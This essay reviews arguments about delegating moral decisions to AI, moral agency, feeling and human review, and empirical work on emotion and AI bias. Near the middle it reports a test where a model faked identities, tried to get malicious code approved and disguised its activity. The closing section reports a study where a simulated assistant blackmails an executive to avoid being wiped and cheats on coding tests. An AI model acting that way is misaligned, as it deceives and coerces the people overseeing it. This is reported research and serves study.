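When the assistant manager chooses, he forms beliefs about the two employees and an intention to dismiss one of them, so his choice is an action. Semler argues that the AI system has no beliefs or intentions, so its selection of a name is mere behaviour, like that of the wind. By using it, Camilla replaces what should have been a moral action with something that merely happens.

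Suppose the person who loses her job is Fabiana, and she thinks it should have been her colleague. The loss harms her no matter who or what made the choice, but only a moral agent can *wrong* her, by violating a duty it owes her. When a robot vacuum cleaner bumps into a child, we might say it did the wrong thing, but it has no duties to violate. The philosopher Linda Eggert describes a "bad luck approach" to such cases, according to which harm from an autonomous system is morally like harm from lightning. Neither she nor Semler is satisfied with this approach.

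Semler explains what is missing with the example of Marcel, who breaks his arm when the wind knocks him over. Marcel has nobody to complain to. If an angry passer-by had pushed him, he could have demanded compensation, an apology and an acknowledgement that the passer-by had mistreated him. Such demands help to restore his standing as someone others may not mistreat. Semler thinks Fabiana loses the chance to make them if software selects her for dismissal. Even an excellent complaints department would not help, because she would have no complaint to bring to it.

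A natural objection is that Marcel was better off with the wind, since a broken arm is bad enough without somebody's malice. Semler replies by comparing Fabiana's dismissal with a bankruptcy, in which everybody at the firm loses a job without anyone violating their rights. Camilla, however, is deliberately dismissing one person, who has a right to a fair decision. A system that cannot violate that right cannot respect it either, so handing it the decision makes the right pointless. Similarly, Semler says, we could avoid breaking promises by never making any, but we would lose what is good about them.

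A more serious objection is that Camilla herself wrongs Fabiana. Semler accepts that Camilla does wrong by delegating, but replies that this lets Fabiana object only to being chosen by an algorithm, when she wants to object that she was the wrong person to dismiss. Spreading responsibility among Camilla, the developers and others would not change this.

This reply is not very convincing. Semler uses "delegating" broadly enough to cover Camilla committing herself to the result of a coin flip. If she commits herself to the system's answer in the same way and then signs the letter, she dismisses Fabiana. Similarly, if a manager chose redundancies with a faulty spreadsheet, an employee he dismissed could complain about losing her job, not only about the spreadsheet. The manager might have looked at the result before accepting it, which Camilla does not, but that difference seems to make her conduct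 worse and Fabiana's complaint stronger. Fabiana can still blame Camilla for the dismissal, but nobody weighed her case and decided against her, and she might reasonably care about that.

### What Camilla gives up

Semler thinks the person who delegates loses something too. She imagines a world of "Moral Shrinking", where AI systems are so reliable that people delegate all their moral decisions to them. People would still set up the systems, but they would rarely do anything of moral importance to one another directly. Semler thinks this would be worse than the present world even if everyone took full responsibility for what the systems did, because moral action is valuable in itself. Similarly, someone who never has a relationship avoids heartbreak but misses something more valuable. Semler doesn't claim that we should perform as many moral actions as possible, since a person can value promises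 without thinking that 101 of them are better than 100.

Delegating moral decisions may also do practical harm. People may lose their moral skills, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins also fear, and become more isolated, since settling moral matters with others is one way of connecting with them. Semler argues that even if Camilla makes a moral decision when she chooses to delegate, she has swapped a hard decision for an easier one, which still shrinks the part of her life in which she acts morally.

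There are some decisions we shouldn't delegate to anyone. Semler says it would be wrong to let somebody else choose her partner's birthday present, because choosing it is part of what she owes her partner. Limits on delegation are easier to change at work. Camilla's company lets executives delegate dismissals, and a company that didn't could rewrite its rules. A company that rewrote them to distance its managers from the results, and then blamed the complexity of the software, would be guilty of what some philosophers call agency laundering.

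These considerations do not favour the assistant manager over the AI system, at least from Camilla's point of view. She gets no practice at deciding whom to dismiss whichever she chooses, and Semler acknowledges that such worries might count against delegating moral decisions in general. Choosing the assistant manager would give him that practice and add one more moral action to the world. But Camilla's main reason for choosing him has to be what she owes Fabiana.

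### When Semler permits delegation

Semler permits people to delegate decisions with moral content to machines when little is at stake for the person affected. An AI calendar, for example, has to decide whose meeting takes priority, and it is implausible that anyone does wrong by using one. The person affected can also waive the objection. Fabiana might prefer the AI system to choose, or she might only care about getting compensation if the dismissal turns out to be unjustified, but Camilla cannot waive the objection for her.

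People should delegate a decision only if doing so does not take away much of their own moral agency. This rules out difficult decisions with high stakes but usually allows easy ones with low stakes, and people might make better use of the time those take.

Semler does not spell out how these conditions fit together. She would prohibit autonomous weapons because the stakes for potential victims are so high, which suggests that high stakes can rule out delegation even when a decision is easy. If people use them at all, she thinks humans need to keep meaningful control over the decision. Waivers are complicated too, because Camilla is choosing which of two employees to dismiss. Both would presumably have to agree to let the system choose, and people who fear for their jobs cannot easily refuse. Without those waivers, the dismissal fails Semler's test because the decision is hard and one of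 the two will lose a livelihood.

Semler allows a possible exception for what the philosopher John Danaher calls tragic choices, in which moral considerations conflict in a way nobody can resolve and any decision leaves a moral taint. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it equally might face such a choice. Semler thinks it might be better for the doctor to let an AI system decide, even though the decision is difficult and the stakes are very high.

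The exception fits awkwardly with the rest of her argument. It spares the doctor, but the patient who doesn't get the ventilator has at least as much at stake as Fabiana and has not waived anything. Perhaps a tragic choice differs because it has no correct answer, so the patient cannot complain that the doctor got it wrong. Semler doesn't develop this idea, and she describes such cases as rare.

Mühlhoff (2026) takes a stricter view. In *New open-access article*, which announces his paper on delegating judgement to language models, he argues that people should only ever use these models as tools. He says users have to keep their own judgement and be able to justify the decision, or delegation risks becoming "moral abdication". One of his case studies is the termination of contracts in public administration, which resembles Camilla's problem. He also argues that the design of an interface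 can hide how much judgement the user has handed over. This is also a problem for Semler's conditions, because Camilla can't ask whether a delegation is permissible if she hasn't noticed that she is delegating.

### Are existing systems agents?

Semler's case against using the AI system depends on her January 2025 claim that existing systems lack mental states, whether having them means having internal representations or behaving in ways best explained by beliefs and desires. Some philosophers already disagreed, including Gudmunsen, who argues that an artificial agent has intentional states, such as beliefs, if it has the right functional states, and that many artificial agents already do. But Gudmunsen agrees that none is yet a moral agent, because none is both autonomous and adequately responsive to moral reasons.

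Semler also answers an objection from Purves and colleagues, who otherwise agree with her. They oppose autonomous weapons but think these weapons act in some morally significant sense because, unlike bullets, they choose whom to attack. Semler says this confuses how much a system can do with whether it is acting. A hurricane is more complex than a gust of wind, but it isn't an agent. She also says that simulating action isn't acting, just as an actor who plays a murderer hasn't murdered anyone.

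Newer systems make the comparison with the weather harder to accept. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 looked up the people who maintained a piece of software, created fake identities and tried to trick one of them into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. This behaviour is hard to describe without mentioning what the model was trying to do. On an account that ties beliefs and desires to patterns of behaviour, it is evidence of agency, but it falls well short of showing that the model cared whether it was doing wrong.

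Fourie doesn't address Semler's argument directly, but his survey shows that the question is still open. Some of the accounts he discusses define agency by behaviour. Others tie it to the biological organisation of living things, and philosophers who apply these accounts have concluded that language models are not agents. He is closer to Semler on moral agency, since he thinks it unlikely that any AI system meets the requirements. Part of Semler's evidence is out of date, however, because her doubts about machine reasoning drew on the planning failures of o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that later systems have surpassed.

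Refuting Semler's claim about agency would not be enough to justify Camilla's use of the system. Semler says a modified version of her argument applies to agents that are not moral agents, such as animals. If the system could act, but not for moral reasons, Fabiana's dismissal would be an action but not a moral one. A defender of the AI option would have to show that the system recognises what it owes Fabiana and chooses partly for that reason.

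## When two decision-makers are equally competent and only one feels

Suppose Camilla's company replaces its AI system with one that does recognise what it owes Fabiana and chooses partly for that reason. The new system has the four capacities Semler thinks moral agency requires, and it judges as well as the assistant manager, but it feels nothing. Fabiana could now complain that the system itself had wronged her, so Semler's objection to the old one no longer applies. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, Semler (2025) asks whether anyone would still have a reason to prefer the assistant manager.

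### Indifference

People who think we never have a reason to prefer the decision-maker that feels, when both are equally competent, accept Indifference. Its latest wording compares conscious moral agents with non-conscious ones. Semler supports it with the example of two human doctors who are equal in every medically relevant way. Both are moral agents, so we have no reason to prefer either. If we then turn down an equally good artificial doctor, we seem to be guilty of speciesism, favouring a being just because of its species.

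The two doctors in the example have more in common than competence and moral agency. Both can suffer and feel sorry for a patient, so the example doesn't show which of these similarities makes them interchangeable.

The charge of speciesism also depends on how Indifference is worded. Semler's earlier version compared human agents with artificial ones, and someone who always chose the human could well be a speciesist. But someone who prefers agents that feel would choose a Martian who felt over a human who didn't, so her preference isn't based on species, though she still has to explain why feeling matters.

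Semler rejects Indifference, though she doesn't claim that humans make better moral decisions. She thinks many decisions call for something besides moral agency, and she proposes that we should be indifferent only when moral agency is all that matters. A defender of Indifference could accept this principle and add that moral agency is always all that matters, so the disagreement is about particular cases.

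### The mechanic and the commander

Mel's car has broken down, and she is in a hurry to get home to her sick cat. The mechanic has to weigh her claim against those of the other customers and decide whether to move her up the queue. Semler thinks it makes no difference whether the mechanic is human or artificial, since either would listen to Mel and take her worry into account. Semler acknowledges that talking to the mechanic might be Mel's only conversation of the day, but doubts that this is enough to require a human.

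Eleanor is a front-line soldier, and her commander has to decide whether to send her on an operation that might kill her. Semler thinks it matters in this case whether the commander is human or artificial, even though both would weigh the same considerations. Soldiers in a unit need to trust one another and feel solidarity. Semler also thinks a commander should feel the weight of such a decision and have to live with it afterwards.

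Many people will agree with her about Eleanor. But the commander also outranks Eleanor, may share her danger and is deciding whether to risk her life, while the mechanic is only deciding how long Mel waits. Any of these differences could explain why we react differently to the two cases, so it helps to change them one at a time.

Authority to give orders does not explain much of the preference for a decision-maker that feels. Drivers are legally required to obey traffic lights, but nobody wants a traffic light to feel anything. Suppose that Eleanor belongs to a volunteer mountain rescue team, whose coordinator can ask her to go out in a storm but cannot order her to. Whether the coordinator would feel anything if she died seems to matter about as much as it would if the coordinator could order her to go.

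Shared danger is a better explanation. To share Eleanor's danger, a commander must be on the mission with her and have interests of its own that the mission could harm. A human commander who works in an office a thousand kilometres away and has never met her hardly shares her danger, however much he feels. A robot that went with her wouldn't share it either if, as Semler holds, nothing can be good or bad for the robot, because it would then have nothing to lose.

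The stakes matter too. If the commander were only choosing who cleans the kitchen, few soldiers would care whether it had feelings, even though its relationship with them would be the same. Semler could accept this, because feeling may matter only when something terrible could happen.

To isolate feeling, imagine two commanders in the same distant office who have the same rank and would give Eleanor the same order. One would lie awake for weeks if she died, and the other would feel nothing. Many people would still prefer the first, and neither rank nor danger can explain this. But their preference may be less about feeling than about competence. In ordinary life, someone untroubled by soldiers' deaths is probably careless about preventing them, and this is hard to forget even when we stipulate that both commanders are equally competent. The example still gives Semler some support, but less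 than her original pair of cases seems to.

### Two asymmetries

Semler bases her verdicts on two differences between human and artificial moral agents. The *moral status asymmetry* is that human moral agents are also moral patients, while artificial ones are not. The *affective asymmetry* is that humans feel their emotions, while artificial agents have at most functional counterparts of them.

The moral status asymmetry depends on Semler's undefended assumption that only a conscious being can be a moral patient. This asymmetry would make dealings between people and artificial agents very one-sided. An artificial commander would have duties to Eleanor without being owed any in return. It would even have to let itself be destroyed to protect a human from a minor violation of rights, unless doing so harmed other people. Most of us think that humans may give their own interests some extra weight,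 which is why nobody has to give a kidney to a stranger, but a machine without interests would have nothing to give extra weight to.

People also could not wrong such a machine by keeping it out of a job, which gives Semler a good answer to the charge of speciesism. Critics usually object that speciesism ignores the interests of animals, but such an artificial agent has no interests to ignore. We might still have reasons to treat it well, for instance because people who are cruel to robots might become crueller to one another, but we would not owe the machine good treatment.

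An artificial commander could know that Eleanor was frightened, but because of the affective asymmetry it could not be frightened for her or feel guilty if she died. Semler stipulates that it notices and weighs everything a human would, so she does not treat this lack of feeling as a defect in its judgement. She argues that the two asymmetries limit the relationships people can have with artificial agents and the ways people can hold those agents responsible.

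### Moral status without feeling

Some philosophers deny that a being has to feel to have moral status. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, distinguishes promoting a being's welfare from respecting its right to run its own life. Both can give us obligations, and he argues that we could owe a being respect even if it had no welfare to promote.

Mogensen's example is Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do, makes reasonably accurate judgements about what is valuable and acts on them, and nobody has manipulated her into having her values. He thinks this is enough to make her autonomous. Autonomy does not require emotions, because a judgement that something is worth doing can make sense of an action even if the agent has no warm feelings about it.

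Mogensen then argues that Artemis has no welfare if she has no pleasures, pains or emotions. Most theories of welfare include some emotional element, and he finds it plausible that nothing can be good for someone who is emotionally indifferent to everything. If so, nobody can benefit or harm Artemis, but they might still wrong her. Suppose a man secretly adds meat to his vegan housemate's stew because he worries that she needs protein. This is wrong even if she avoids meat for the sake of animals and not for her own good, so respecting people's choices is not only a way of looking after their welfare.

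He also borrows an example from the philosopher David Chalmers, who imagines "Vulcans", conscious beings with intellectual and moral goals but no pleasure, pain or emotion. Mogensen asks whether it would be acceptable to kill any number of them to give a hamster a huckleberry. This seems obviously wrong, which is hard to explain if only beings with feelings matter morally.

This does not refute Semler, because Vulcans are conscious and her artificial agents are not. Mogensen leaves open whether an autonomous agent has to be conscious, though he worries that counting only conscious agents as autonomous resembles a prejudice against unconscious ones. The Vulcans do show that one of Semler's two asymmetries can hold without the other. If a Vulcan commanded Eleanor's unit, Eleanor could wrong the Vulcan, but the Vulcan would not grieve for her.

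Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, challenge Semler's assumption more directly. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who counts someone as a full member of society if she has two "moral powers", the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good, or a view of what is worth pursuing in life. They argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person, with its own claims against the rest of us. They don't think any current system qualifies, and they expect designers would have to build these powers in deliberately.

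Semler's artificial agents would probably have a sense of justice, since they act for moral reasons. Whether they would have a conception of the good is less clear, because an agent could weigh Mel's interests perfectly without having any aims of its own. If it did have such aims, then by Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's argument it would be a person, and the moral status asymmetry would not hold.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's argument depends on Rawls's account of a person, which he designed for political questions among citizens who disagree about religion and philosophy. Someone could respond that the account is wrong if it counts a machine that feels nothing as a person. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that response is defensible, and one of them briefly supported it in earlier work. But they prefer to accept artificial persons and rethink what we would owe them, which need not be the same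 as what we owe one another.

None of this undermines the affective asymmetry, because Semler's artificial agents feel nothing by definition. If the moral status asymmetry fails, her case for a human commander has to depend mainly on what the commander would feel. Her answer to the charge of speciesism would also be weaker, since an artificial person we excluded from a job might have a legitimate complaint.

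### When the human makes more mistakes

Semler assumes that both agents are equally competent so that differences in competence cannot explain our preference. In practice, one will usually be better. Suppose a human and a machine could each make the same 1,000 decisions, and the human would get 50 wrong while the machine would get 20 wrong. Choosing the human would mean accepting 30 extra errors, and we can ask how many of those a relationship with someone who feels could justify.

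Semler's argument doesn't establish whether the human is still preferable when the human makes more errors, because a reason strong enough to break a tie may be too weak to justify any errors at all. Suppose the human makes 30 more errors than the artificial agent over 1,000 decisions, the relationship adds a value of *v* to each decision, and each error does harm *c*. The human is the better choice only if 1,000*v* is greater than 30*c*, so the value added to each decision must exceed 3% of the harm from one error.

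In the mechanic's case, an error might make a customer wait an extra hour. Three per cent of an hour is just under two minutes, and plenty of people would give up two minutes to deal with someone friendly. In the commander's case, if one wrong order in ten gets a soldier killed, the 30 extra errors lead to three more deaths. It is hard to believe that the commander's grief could make up for them. This is awkward for Semler, because we most want a decision-maker to feel something when errors are worst.

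Splitting the decisions between the human and the machine would lead to fewer errors than giving them all to the human. Suppose a relationship matters in only 200 of the 1,000 decisions, and that each decision-maker's error rate is the same for every kind of decision. If the human makes those 200 and the machine makes the other 800, they will make 10 and 16 errors respectively. The total is 26, six more than the machine would make alone, so the relationship has to justify only six extra errors. Having the human make every decision would add another 24, which the relationship couldn't justify because it doesn't matter in those decisions.

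It also matters who suffers from the errors. A patient could reasonably accept a slightly higher risk to herself to keep a doctor she knows. But if the mechanic wrongly moves Mel up the queue, the other customers have to wait, and they get nothing out of her friendly conversation.

The figure of 30 also doesn't show which people the errors affect. If the human would have made all 20 of the machine's errors too, nobody does worse under the machine. If none of the errors overlap, the machine gets 50 cases right that the human would have got wrong, but it fails 20 people whom the human would have treated correctly. Those 20 have a real grievance, but it is hard to see why it should outweigh the grievances the other 50 would have had under the human.

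A relationship can therefore justify a few minor errors that affect people who value it, but almost no fatal errors unless the people at risk have freely accepted them.

### A reason to prefer a human and a right to one

Semler argues only that we sometimes have a reason to prefer a human decision, not that anyone has a right to one. Other reasons, such as a lower error rate, can outweigh it. A right would let Eleanor demand a human commander and would oblige the army to provide one even if this were expensive. She may have a good reason to prefer the commander who trained her, but the army can still transfer him.

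European law already contains something like a right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. But Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that the law does not explain how to judge the quality of a human review.

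The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the people who build and use AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that humans can oversee them effectively and can override or stop them. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028. Both the Act and California's employment law require a human but don't require that human to feel anything, so a bored official who has never met the applicant could satisfy them.

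In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) doubts that anyone can justify a general right to a human decision. He points out that people choose the design and training data of every machine-learning system, so people are always involved to some extent. The right is therefore meaningful only if it requires a human to step in after the machine has classified somebody. Huq considers four possible grounds for this requirement, mainly in state decisions on matters such as bail and welfare.

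- **Accuracy.** Huq argues that machines often make fewer errors than people at the tasks both can do. A legal system cannot promise that every decision will be correct, so what matters is the error rate across all cases.
- **The person's own interests.** People may want to take part in the decision or explain something the machine has missed. Huq replies that human review can introduce new errors, and that wealthier people may be more likely to ask for it. He also thinks that having a powerful stranger examine your failings can be less dignified than an impersonal decision.
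- **How the state decides.** The state should arguably give reasons and treat people as individuals. But officials often act without giving reasons, and human judgement also relies on generalisations.
- **Effects on society.** Officials might trust machines too much, or use them to gain power over the public. Huq thinks that audits and limits on concentrated power would deal with this better than a right that each person has to claim separately.

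The hardest case for Huq is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who did not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when someone took the trouble to look. Huq accepts that the case is troubling but would rather correct the faulty system for everyone than rely on individual appeals.

Huq's evidence against human review is mixed. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply and almost doubled in some places. This doesn't show which sentences were wrong, and Huq acknowledges that a disparity is not necessarily a fault. He also cites studies in which probation officers made predictions of reoffending less accurate by overriding a scoring tool. These studies are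 better evidence about errors, but predicting reoffending is not a moral decision like the one Eleanor's commander has to make.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the idea that human judgement is so flawed that machines must be an improvement, arguing that this idea overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, is closer to Huq. He concludes that the right in Article 22 has failed in all its aims, including accuracy and dignity, and he wants the law to provide other ways for people to shape and contest automated decisions.

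Semler's argument suggests a reason to want human review that Huq does not properly consider. Huq says that wanting a human to review a decision may be little more than an aesthetic preference, and that our children may not share it. Eleanor could answer that she wants her commander to care whether she dies, which is hardly a matter of taste. This might support a right to human review in a few relationships, but not one as broad as Article 22, since almost nobody needs a loan officer to be upset about rejecting their application.

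According to Shany (2023), people have justified new human rights with moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. Eleanor's answer provides a moral claim, but a campaign for a right would also have to show that unfeeling commanders were a real problem and that a new right would help.

Huq would not let a machine command Eleanor's unit either, because he excludes ethical and other morally charged judgements from machine decision-making. But his reason is technical, since in 2020 he saw no prospect of machine learning handling such judgements in the foreseeable future. Semler stipulates that the artificial commander can handle them, so Huq's reason would not apply to it, and his point about error rates would favour the machine if it made fewer mistakes than a human. Eleanor would then have to argue that a commander who cares about her is worth some additional risk,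 and the other soldiers in her unit would have to agree to that risk too.

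## Does feeling improve moral judgement, and should machines have it?

Semler stipulates that the two commanders judge equally well, but in practice feeling might improve or impair people's judgement. If people judge well partly because they feel, a machine without feeling may never match a good human commander, and we would have a much simpler reason to prefer the human. If feeling mostly distorts judgement, the Andersons' case for an unemotional machine is stronger.

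Studies of people with weak or damaged emotions can be evidence about how feeling affects moral judgement or about how it affects motivation. Someone who knows she ought to visit her father in hospital but stays at home has judged correctly and isn't motivated enough to go. If a lack of feeling mainly weakens motivation in people, the same problem may not arise in a machine built to act on its conclusions.

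### People with damaged social emotions

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, helps generate emotions, especially social ones such as compassion and guilt. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six people with damage to this region on both sides of the brain. Their intellects were generally intact, but they had little empathy or embarrassment. The comparison groups were 12 healthy people and 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain.

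Everyone read 50 hypothetical scenarios and said whether they would perform a particular action. Eighteen had no moral content. Eleven were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The other 21 were "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. The three groups of participants differed only on the personal dilemmas, where the patients were more likely to say yes.

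They differed on 13 of those 21, all hard cases such as smothering one's baby to save a number of people. The patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group. If a healthy person had a 40% chance of saying yes to one of these dilemmas, a patient would have a chance of about 76%. Every patient said no in the eight easier cases, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it.

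So the patients could still tell right from wrong in most cases. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that, without the usual horror at the act, they fell back on explicit norms, including one that favours saving more lives. This is good evidence that emotion affects some moral judgements, but it doesn't show that emotion improves them, since a utilitarian would say that the patients got the hard cases right.

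Measurements of skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, also suggest that emotion affects these answers. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people who react more strongly to such dilemmas are less willing to endorse the harm, while patients with ventromedial damage endorse it without reacting first. By contrast, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that people with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, showed more arousal and approved fewer of the sacrifices than the comparison group did.

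*Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* argues that many of the dilemmas were unsuitable, and that giving answers that fit a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, doesn't show that a person believes it. Koenigs and colleagues then reanalysed their data using only the suitable dilemmas, and the patients still gave unusually utilitarian answers.

Emotion may matter to moral judgement, but probably not by producing an immediate aversion to harm that people need effortful reasoning to overcome. If this popular idea were right, distracting or hurrying people should make utilitarian answers rarer. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a meta-analysis of experiments that tried this, found almost no effect on hard personal dilemmas (standardised difference 0.05, 95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.14).

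The patients are also a poor model of an agent that feels nothing. They had too little compassion and too much temper, whereas a machine without feeling would have neither compassion nor temper. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Patients with this damage rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, which Koenigs and colleagues attribute to poorly controlled frustration. *The role of social cognition in decision making* adds that the game involved real money, whereas nobody had to act on an answer about the boxcar.

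Cases where people agree on the answer provide better evidence about the quality of judgement. For example, almost everyone thinks a man has done something terrible if he puts what he believes is poison in a colleague's coffee, even if it turns out to be sugar. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review, reports that patients with ventromedial damage judge attempted and accidental harms mostly by the outcome and make the mistake of neglecting the intention. But weak emotion may not be the only cause, because the review suggests that these patients have trouble considering anything beyond what they are currently experiencing. A machine could make the same mistake, or avoid it by weighing evidence about what the man intended.

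### Knowing that something is wrong and caring about it

Psychopaths feel little guilt or empathy, so researchers have asked whether they can tell right from wrong. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* recounts an influential early study in which James Blair found that psychiatric patients with a legal classification of psychopathic disorder had difficulty distinguishing moral wrongs, such as hitting a classmate, from breaches of convention, such as talking out of turn.

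A test like Blair's treats a rule as moral if breaking it is especially serious, no authority can waive it, and people justify it by the welfare of victims. *Psychopaths and blame* points out that a rule can meet some of these criteria and not others. Pinching someone hurts them, but it is plausibly less serious than parking across the entrance to a motorway at rush hour. Boxers can waive their right not to be punched, although it is clearly a moral right. Someone could therefore fail the test and still know that it is wrong to hurt people.

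Some later studies found that people with psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice one person for many, but others found no difference. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis that found only a small relationship between these traits and unusual moral judgements. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that the traits affected what people would choose, but not what they judged acceptable. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study of American online workers in which some participants said whether they found an action acceptable and others said whether society would. The answers suggest that psychopathy involves both a different understanding of society's norms and different personal standards.

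These studies suggest that weak emotion harms conduct more than judgement. However, the standard dilemmas may miss some effects on judgement. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that they test abstract principles, which a person can apply by reasoning about words, and not judgements about causing distress. In that research, participants with strong psychopathic traits reported threatening people and using force to get money or goods.

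A machine that lacks concern for others would not necessarily behave like a psychopath. A psychopath who robs someone wants the money, and his lack of concern only removes a reason not to take it. A machine with no self-interested goals would not have that motive. The danger would come if it had acquired some other goal that hurting people would serve.

### Whom empathy favours

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks affective empathy is a bad guide to whom we should help. In his 2016 book *Against Empathy*, he compares it to a spotlight, which picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. We empathise more readily with people who are near or like us, and we cannot feel a thousand times as much empathy for a thousand strangers as for one. Bloom discusses an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues in which participants could move a seriously ill girl up a waiting list, ahead of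 other children. Those who imagined how she felt were more willing to do so. A mechanic who felt sorry for Mel and her sick cat might likewise move her ahead of other customers.

Bloom's argument is a good one about sharing out scarce help. It has less force when only one person's interests are at stake, since a doctor with one frightened patient has nobody else to neglect. Bloom wants people to act from compassion, guided by reasoning about what will help. By compassion he means caring about others without sharing their suffering, which in people is still a feeling. His argument therefore supports an agent with different feelings at least as much as one with none.

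The difference matters because what psychologists call "empathic concern" is close to what Bloom calls compassion. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* links weaker concern in people who have difficulty identifying their own emotions to a greater willingness to sacrifice one person for many. Removing all feeling would end favouritism towards the girl on the waiting list, but it might also reduce reluctance to use her for other people's benefit.

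### Sympathy and precedent in court

Sympathy is a particular problem for judges, who are supposed to apply the same law to people they pity and people they dislike. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the appeal varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges but hardly affected GPT-4o, which followed precedent. Changing the prompt did not make GPT-4o behave more like the judges.

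Someone who worries about favouritism will probably prefer GPT-4o's behaviour, since a likeable defendant isn't usually entitled to a different reading of the law. But the students in the same experiment also followed precedent instead of sympathy, and they have feelings, so a lack of feeling isn't needed to explain GPT-4o's result. Experience on the bench may teach judges when a rule leads to injustice, or it may make them more comfortable bending rules for people they like. We can't tell which from the experiment, because it compared what influenced the decisions and did not establish which decisions were right.

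In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a post about this research, Posner and Saran conclude that AI should support human judges and not try to replicate them entirely. They say human judging contains something AI cannot replicate "by its nature", but an experiment on one model from 2024 can't establish that. Coan and Surden (2025) offer a better reason for caution. They compare the seeming neutrality of language models' legal analysis with an old hope, going back at least to Bentham, of removing human subjectivity from judging. A model with no feeling for the defendant could still favour one contestable reading of the law over another.

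### Bias without feeling

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. A preprint names the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people, as the Andersons might have hoped. But they also had a stronger omission bias, a tendency to prefer doing nothing even when acting would lead to a better result.

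A second study, with 490 participants, found the omission bias again, along with a bias toward answering "no" that people didn't have. Cheung and colleagues report that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer this way, so the wording of a question could change the advice. For example, a model might answer "no" whether a nurse asks if she should report a colleague's mistake or if she should keep quiet about it. Both biases persisted in more naturalistic cases, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

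Biases also appear outside moral dilemmas. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025) assessed 20 models for 30 cognitive biases, using 30,000 tests. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in which models' biases in clinical recommendations were often larger than those of practising doctors. Newer models may do better on any of these tests, and we can't infer from the 2024 results how a 2026 model would advise the nurse. Still, the tests show that a model can display humanlike biases without our having to assume that it feels anything.

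A model can pick up omission bias from human writing, as it can favouritism. People may prefer inaction partly because they expect to feel guiltier about harm they cause than about harm they allow, and a model can learn this pattern without feeling guilt. Later training can add other biases, for instance by rewarding cautious answers.

A shared model also makes bias more uniform. When managers each have their own favourites, an employee who loses out with one may do well with another, but if 1,000 managers use the same model, she may lose out with all of them.

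### Functional emotions in a language model

A machine without feeling might still have something like emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for internal representations of emotion in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics about characters feeling that emotion, and told it not to name the emotion. They then recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For each emotion, they averaged the activations across its stories, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed some patterns that also appear in neutral text. The result was an "emotion vector", a direction in the activations that corresponds to an emotion such as desperation or calm.

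The vectors respond to meaning, not only to emotional words. In a message from a user who mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, raising only the dose from a safe to a dangerous level changed how strongly the vectors were active.

The team also steered the model by adding a multiple of a vector to its activations while it worked. In one simulation, the model plays a company's AI assistant that learns from emails that it is about to be wiped and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The model blackmailed him in 22% of runs without steering. Steering towards desperation raised the rate to 72%, and steering towards calm reduced it to zero. In coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from desperation and about 70% of the time when steered equally strongly towards it.

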